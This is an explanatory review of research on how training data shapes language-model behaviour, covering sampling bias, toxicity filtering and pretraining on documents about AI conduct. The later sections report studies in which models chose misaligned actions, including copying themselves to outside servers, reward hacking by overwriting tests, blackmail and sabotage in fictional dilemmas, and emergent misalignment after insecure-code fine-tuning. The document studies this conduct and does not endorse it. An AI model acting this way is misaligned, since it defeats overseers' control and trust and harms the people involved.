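Frequency could explain part of the reversal. Shapira and colleagues suggest that one-shot games are common in training text and that post-training reinforces the textbook answers, but they did not count how often either kind of game appears in a corpus.

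The gap may also arise because base models make better use of the prompt. From the second round onwards, the prompt contains a record of how these particular players behave, and base models are trained to continue such records. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training methods make models worse at adapting to a new distribution given in the prompt. If weaker use of the players' history explains the gap, approval has little to do with it. Replacing each history with one from a different pair of players would test this explanation. If it is correct, base models should lose much of their lead.

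### Averages, ideals and samples

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for a pull towards ideals in models' own answers in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (later retitled *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*). One experiment used an invented hobby, "glubbing", which a model can't have learned about in pretraining. The prompt listed the hours that 100 people spent glubbing, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and gave each person a grade from A+ to D−. The researchers asked GPT-4 to report the average in 100 runs and to pick a sample number of hours in another 100.

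| Which hours earned the best grades | Average reported by GPT-4 | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Hours near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly every time, but its samples shifted towards the hours with better grades. There was no significant shift without grades or with random ones. The shift was less than 2 hours upwards but more than 8 downwards, so a pull of fixed strength doesn't describe it. The request to "pick" a number is slightly ambiguous, because it could be read as asking for one with a good grade, but the shift remained when the researchers tried other wordings, including an explicit instruction to avoid the bias.

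The researchers also tested 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate prompts, they asked for the average number, the ideal number, and the number without specifying either. For 304 of the 444 quantities with usable answers (68%), GPT-4's answer to the unspecified question differed from its average in the direction of its ideal. The table shows this share for five pairs of Llama models. It should be about 50% if there is no pull towards the ideal.

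| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Post-training increased the share in every pair, but most of the effect was already present in the base models, which averaged 12 points above 50%, compared with 19 points above for the post-trained models. The preference for ideals therefore doesn't come only from human ratings. It also tended to be stronger in larger models.

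Pretraining text could produce this shift toward ideals through ordinary frequency matching. If people write more often about how much sleep they should get than about how much they actually get, a model will be more likely to give the recommended figure. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not examine any corpus, and they leave open where the ideals come from. The ideals may also differ from human ones, since the shifts in GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation (−0.02) with those in people's answers to the same kind of question.

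For some quantities, a skewed distribution could also explain why a model's estimate differs from the average. In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate was on the same side of the average as the ideal, which was usually shorter than the average. But if four patients recover in 2 weeks and a fifth takes 12, the average is 4 weeks. A model that gave the typical recovery time of 2 weeks would fall below that average even if the ideal had no effect on its estimate. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because its distribution was symmetrical.

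### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

A model's answers can be pulled towards an ideal, and post-training can also make them less varied, so that a practice that a minority of people follow disappears from the output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, the model gave 70% and 30%. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

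For some prompts, raising the temperature can't restore a 70–30 split between the two most likely answers. The natural logarithms of their probabilities differed by 14, which makes one answer over a million times as probable as the other. A 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the target shares and the actual shares. A distance of zero means a perfect match, and answering A every time in the 70–30 example gives a distance of 0.30. The table shows the average over five target distributions.

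| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The three base models were also unreliable samplers, but post-training made all of them worse. In OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, had an error of 0.17.

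The same thing happened with real opinions. GPT-4o answered 100 survey questions as each of 100 imaginary Americans, based on descriptions that gave details such as party, age group and income. In a smaller set of repeated trials, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the person-question pairs. Each description fits many people who disagree with one another, even if any one of them might well be that consistent. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results. Asking the model to estimate the distribution of answers directly cut the error to 0.22.

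A model may learn how common a practice is and still never reproduce it. For example, a post-trained model might correctly estimate that 30% of people would keep extra change from a cashier, yet never write a character who does.

These results also affect how to read the glubbing experiment. When hours near the average got the best grades, Sivaprasad and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4's samples and the original list. Their Mann–Whitney test detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another, but not whether it is less varied, so a model that answered 45 every time would also pass.

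### Causes and remedies

Human ratings may narrow output even when raters have no moral objection to the missing answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Reinforcement learning, as explained earlier, ideally multiplies an answer's base probability p by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If raters reward familiarity by an amount α log p, the new probability is proportional to

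p × exp(α log p / β) = p^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, that temperature is 0.5, which cuts a practice's frequency from 30% to about 16%, as in the earlier example. Post-training could therefore make a rare form of cheating rarer and a common white lie more common, even if no rater judged either one.

But typicality bias can't be the whole cause. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as instruction tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OLMo-2's sampling got worse during instruction tuning, before preference training. Instruction data often gives only one good answer per request, which may teach a model to concentrate on a single answer.

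Verbalized Sampling, a method from October 2025, gets around the problem without retraining. The user asks for several possible answers with a probability for each, and then draws from that list. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the method makes output from GPT-4, Claude and Gemini more varied. On the survey questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between this method and their own request for a distribution. The paper that introduced the method also compares outputs with corpus frequencies, which few studies of post-trained models do. But the training data of commercial models is secret, so a public corpus is only a proxy for it.

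Fine-tuning on varied human answers can also restore diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two independent answers to the same question match, then divides the model's rate by the human rate. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers, two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that always gives the same answer would have a ratio of 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

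Three of the four instruction-tuned models tested on large social surveys started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started above 1 and others below it, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make output narrow, and its effect depends on the examples. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model matches the real frequencies, though, since a model that turned a 70–30 split into 30–70 would also score 1.

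### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Asking a model to describe a distribution works only if the model has learned it, and for many societies it apparently hasn't. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people judged 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating. The survey measures what people approve of, so the norms it covers are prescriptive.

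The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. They also only weakly tracked which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. Some reduction in variation is reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about a country should guess close to the world average. With a correlation of about 0.3, the estimates with the smallest squared error would vary only about 30% as much as the real ratings. The lack of accurate information about each society is therefore a larger problem than excessive caution.

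Frequency in text may explain why the models did better on some behaviours than others. They distinguished societies most accurately on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often respondents named vulgarity as the main objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so training data contains more about these differences. The researchers did not count such discussions, and 15 behaviours is a small sample.

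Prompting in local languages raised the correlations modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12, so some information about norms may be easier to retrieve in the language it was written in. When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States ranked second. These answers were closer to the models' estimates for the United States than to what Americans in the survey said.

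All four models also rated the behaviours as less acceptable, on average, than respondents did. This is consistent with post-training making the models stricter, but the researchers tested no base models. The samples may also contribute to the gap, since about 70% of respondents were students, although mentioning students in the prompt barely improved GPT-5's accuracy.

### Telling a rule from a habit

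A model that joins an unfamiliar group can't rely on pretraining and has to work out the norms from what it observes. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer, usually a small model, among agents debating difficult exam questions. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". The researchers chose arbitrary rules that were unlikely to appear in any training data.

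Giving the newcomer only a record of earlier debates rarely led it to follow the rule. A separate step that revised its messages to fit the group's style worked better, but the results varied widely with the type of rule. The newcomer also copied habits that the other agents shared but nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol, often more frequently than it followed the rule. It kept copying them even when doing so carried a penalty. In these experiments, the group's common habits influenced the output even when they were unrelated to its rules. Revision methods that considered which messages the group had rejected reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

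## Toxic language and stories about AI: removing and adding documents

Most studies of lying and cheating do not examine the pretraining corpus, but researchers studying toxic language and the conduct of AI systems have trained similar models on corpora with certain documents removed or added. These experiments can show whether changing the corpus changes the output, although few report directly comparable rates of a behavior in the corpus and in the output.

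### Filtering toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored each document with Perspective API, a tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to contain profanity, insults, threats or attacks on identity groups. Removing documents that scored above 0.7 cut C4 by 14%, and removing those above 0.3 cut it by 39%. These percentages only roughly measure how common toxic text is in C4, because the tool was trained on forum comments and flags some neutral text.

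Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output. They were also the worst at recognising toxic language, even after fine-tuning on that task. Most filters also made models worse at answering ordinary questions.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
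| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from having less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the scores.

Removing documents that a classifier rated as low quality unexpectedly made models more toxic. This may be partly because toxic text is often well written. Books scored highest for both profanity and sexual content but were also among the sources rated highest for quality, so a quality filter can raise the share of such text. But this doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality documents also made models more toxic.

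The prompt affected toxic output more than whether any one source was in the training data. A model trained on the whole Pile scored 88.9 for toxic output after toxic prompts and 45.4 after non-toxic ones. Leaving out books, about 7% of the data, lowered these scores only to 87.4 and 43.5.

### Adding toxic text

Filtering makes sense if developers use the base model as it is, but most models go through post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining could make toxicity easier to remove later. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus posts from the message board 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five points. They trained two models at each level.

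The researchers then tried to reduce toxicity with instruction tuning, preference training, a prompt asking for respectful output, and steering. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it as the model writes. The table shows Perspective API's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts.

| Later step | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
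|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without any later step, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, as frequency would suggest. After each later step, it was less toxic. The reduction was small after instruction tuning and large after preference training. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose with more.

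The scores measure how toxic the output was, not how often it was toxic, so they don't test frequency matching. Many of the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic replies, which helps explain why even the model trained on clean text scored above 30.

Strong steering also harmed the model trained on 4chan more than the clean model. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the strongly steered clean model and the 4chan model with medium steering, which had a similar loss of 2.85. The 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

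A test of resistance to attack has the same problem. Li and colleagues used an algorithm to search for text that would make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% of those to the 4chan model. A difference this large could easily arise by chance, and without steering the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

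### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues explain their results by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some must share directions. If toxicity shares a direction with unrelated concepts, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs those concepts. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

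entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a unit vector, so the overlap is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors along the same line. In a tiny model with four internal dimensions and 12 sequences to learn, the rare sequences became less entangled as they became more common in the training data. Merullo and colleagues similarly found that models represent frequently mentioned facts in a simpler form.

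The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from different parts of each model. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text, although more parts of that model reached high accuracy. These results suggest toxicity was easier to detect inside that model, but they don't measure how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts.

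Context conditioning could also explain the result. Posts on 4chan look very different from ordinary web pages, so a model might learn to associate toxicity with one recognisable kind of text. A prompt or steering could then move the model away from that kind of text. Spreading the same amount of toxic language across ordinary-looking pages would test this, because toxicity would no longer be tied to a distinctive type of document.

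### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep the subject matter of harmful documents while changing what the documents teach. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for safety and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They had another model rewrite mildly unsafe pages with explanations and warnings. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles about why such requests are wrong.

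The researchers instruction-tuned all the models on data that included safety examples. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last step.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
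| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the models slightly more compliant with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. But this compliance result measures how well safety training survived further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the filtered base model wrote more harmful text. In the base model, the full method cut the success rate of harmful requests from 44% to 11%.

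The later rows don't isolate the effect of frequency either. Refusals and moral articles change how harmful subjects appear, but they also add examples of the desired behaviour, so a model could be safer because it has learned to refuse rather than because harmful text is rarer.

The full method also inserts a special marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining, then has the model avoid continuations likely to lead to that marker. This lowered the success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the marker was added only during instruction tuning. Like the source labels that help models learn which documents to trust, the marker works without removing the text it describes.

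### Writing about AI

Toxic posts are examples of toxic language, but articles about deceitful AI usually only describe the behavior. They may still affect what a model later predicts an "AI assistant" would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were a separate midtraining stage with longer, higher-quality documents.

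For one model, the researchers used a list of keywords to filter out text about AI. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and they replaced the flagged documents with other text from the same corpus. For other models, they kept the original data and added artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

In each test question, the model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as reporting a security flaw or using it to copy itself to an outside server. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the artificial documents around the same scenarios. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after instruction tuning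 and preference training, with no system prompt (standing instructions that describe the assistant).

| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad AI conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad AI conduct added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
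| Bad AI conduct added at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good AI conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good AI conduct added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Good AI conduct added at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Adding documents about good conduct helped by far the most, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI also helped, which supports the idea that existing writing about AI makes models choose worse actions. But the filter was broad enough to catch news about a robot that finds land mines as well as stories of murderous computers, so the result can't be attributed to stories of misconduct alone. Tice and colleagues did not measure what share of the original text showed AI behaving badly.

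The percentages don't show how often a model would misbehave in practice. A model guessing at random between the two options would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% may partly reflect weak understanding. But knowing less about AI would push a model towards 50%, so it can't explain why filtering lowered the rate to 30.9%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest.

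### Why the balance of documents can't explain the results

Adding documents about good AI conduct divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about eight, from 0.81 to 0.10, while adding an equal amount of text about bad conduct multiplied the odds by only 1.28. If models simply matched the ratio of bad to good AI conduct in the corpus, these two effects should have been related. The first would require about seven times as many new documents about good conduct as there were natural ones. The second would require the new documents about bad conduct to equal just 28% of the natural ones.

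If only the number of documents mattered, bad conduct would have had to outnumber good conduct by about 25 to 1 in the original corpus, because the two additions were about the same size. A model that matched this ratio would choose the misaligned action 96% of the time, not the observed 44.7%. The content of the documents must also matter. The good documents often described an AI considering the misaligned option and explained why it chose the other one, which may have taught the models more than a simple example would.

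Timing also mattered. Models trained on documents about bad conduct throughout training got about 11 times as many tokens of them as models trained on them only in midtraining, though the documents made up about 1% of the midtraining text in both cases. The base model trained on them only in midtraining chose the misaligned action more often (67.2% versus 50.8%), so a higher count or a higher share of the whole corpus did not predict worse behaviour. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, and they trained only one model for each condition.

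### What survives post-training

Post-training narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. On the article questions, the model trained on good conduct throughout scored 35.5 points lower than the unfiltered model before post-training and 21.7 points lower afterwards. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good conduct scored 9.3% and the unfiltered model scored 33.5%.

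The advantage from filtering lasted less well, falling from 13.8 points to 4.1. Surprisingly, the model that had seen bad conduct throughout training ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later, as in the 4chan experiment. That can't be a general rule, because models that saw the same kind of documents late in training remained worse than the unfiltered model.

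Post-training also raised the rate of misaligned choices in the models trained on good conduct. The rate rose by 4 points in models that had seen the documents throughout, 14 points in those that had seen them only at the very end and 18 points in those that had seen them only in midtraining. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, since the post-training data dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test covered deception and power-seeking. Stronger post-training might have closed more of the gap. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 17.3% and 15.2% of the time under the same conditions.

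The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The differences in alignment largely persisted after further fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions.

### Documents that describe reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a smaller experiment on one kind of misconduct, reward hacking, which means earning a high score while defeating the purpose of the task, for example by replacing the test that checks a program. They continued training base models on two sets of artificial documents about Anthropic's model, Claude. One set claimed that Claude always hacks its reward when it can and the other that it never does, but neither contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

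| Model | Before the documents | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The two sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference came from the documents' claims rather than how often they mentioned the subject. Even after training on documents that described hacking at every opportunity, the models hacked less than 10% of the time. The effect also varied by model. One of the larger models did not hack more after the "always" documents, and the smallest did not hack less after the "never" documents.

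Mentioning a practice can make a model think about it more often, even when the document is meant to discourage it. In the largest model, reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after the "always" documents, and to 2.2% after the "never" documents. Some of the "never" documents said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

More serious hacking was rare. After light training that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model tried to overwrite the tests for its Python programs in 0.09% of cases if it had been trained on the "always" documents, compared with 0.02% without any documents. Realistic post-training reduced this rate to about zero. Smaller effects on sycophancy and reward hacking sometimes remained, especially after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues tested instruction tuning and reinforcement learning separately,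 and expect using both to weaken the effects further.

### Actions and reasons

In later work at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Their paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They argue that earlier safety training, mostly ordinary chats, did not cover cases where a model acts on its own using software tools, so in those cases the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters.

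Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This is a form of context conditioning, since the name affects which character the model continues. The suggestion that science fiction taught the model to expect bad conduct is an inference, because the researchers did not count such stories in its pretraining corpus.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then trained it on new responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets showed the same good behaviour in similar situations, so the frequency of good actions can't explain the difference.

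A larger set of the improved examples lowered the rate on the original dilemmas to about 1%, but training on such dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on this kind of data, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples.

Conversations about users' own ethical dilemmas worked better. In these, the assistant only advised people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Three million tokens of this advice produced the same gain as about 85 million tokens of direct examples, and the resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. The quality of the answers was crucial. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer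 to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why).

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail or similar tests. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

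In experiments by Tice and colleagues, two collections of fiction about kind AI characters did much worse than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply the stories' lessons to very different situations. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories described the characters' reasoning and emotions. Either difference could explain why Anthropic's stories worked better, but neither team varied the two separately.

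### Insecure code and malicious models

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also affect a model's behavior more broadly than developers intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

One explanation resembles the account by Joshi and colleagues, in which models imitate different groups of authors. Fine-tuning would make a model more likely to imitate the groups that would plausibly have written the new examples. If malicious people write insecure code more often than others do, training on insecure code should make the model more likely to imitate malicious people in general.

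The main objection is that most insecure code comes from poor programmers and very little from malicious ones. A model that had learned these base rates should therefore become a worse programmer when trained on such code, rather than a malicious one. On this view, emergent misalignment counts against the explanation, which would work only if the model had learned that nearly everyone who writes insecure code means harm.

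Defenders reply that the explanation only has to account for the increase in malicious answers over the original model. Such answers remain fairly rare after this kind of fine-tuning, so the model need not treat most people who write insecure code as malicious. It can also become more likely to imitate poor programmers.

A hypothetical calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose 79.9% of authors are careful and write insecure code 10% of the time, 20% are careless and write it 80% of the time, and 0.1% are malicious and always write it. The table shows which type of author probably wrote a series of examples if all of them are insecure, come from one author and are otherwise independent.

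| Insecure examples | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 33.2% | 66.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | about 0% | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| 25 | about 0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

After one insecure example, the author is almost certainly not malicious, but the chance of malice has quadrupled. That chance grows with each further insecure example, because even careless programmers sometimes write secure code. The base-rate objection is therefore right about a single example but weaker when the whole dataset is insecure.

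The calculation also raises a problem for the defenders. With enough examples, an ideal reasoner would become nearly certain that the author was malicious, but the fine-tuned models usually don't behave as if this were nearly certain. Real fine-tuning may not work like this calculation, or the corpus may contain programmers so careless that they never write secure code, in which case more examples wouldn't help distinguish them from attackers.

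Blatant flaws in code are better evidence of malice than easily missed bugs. By one informal estimate, about a sixth of the examples in the original dataset add an unrequested command, chmod 777, that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. In another example, a health app uses a Python function to decode insurance details sent by users, although the function's documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. Such flaws aren't conclusive evidence, since beginners also ignore warnings and grant too many permissions.

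Nobody in this dispute has counted how often malicious and incompetent authors write each kind of flaw. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one model on common beginners' mistakes and another on equally serious flaws that look deliberate. If models infer who wrote the code, the second should become more malicious than the first.

Research on inoculation prompting, which Tice and colleagues cite, offers some indirect support, suggesting that bad behaviour is less likely to spread to other situations when the training prompt gives an explicit context for it. For example, a prompt that asks for insecure code would explain the flaws without implying that the code's author is malicious, even if the code stayed the same.

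Changing the pretraining documents about AI did not prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout pretraining, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. This may be because the corpus still contains many malicious people, whom the model can learn to imitate.
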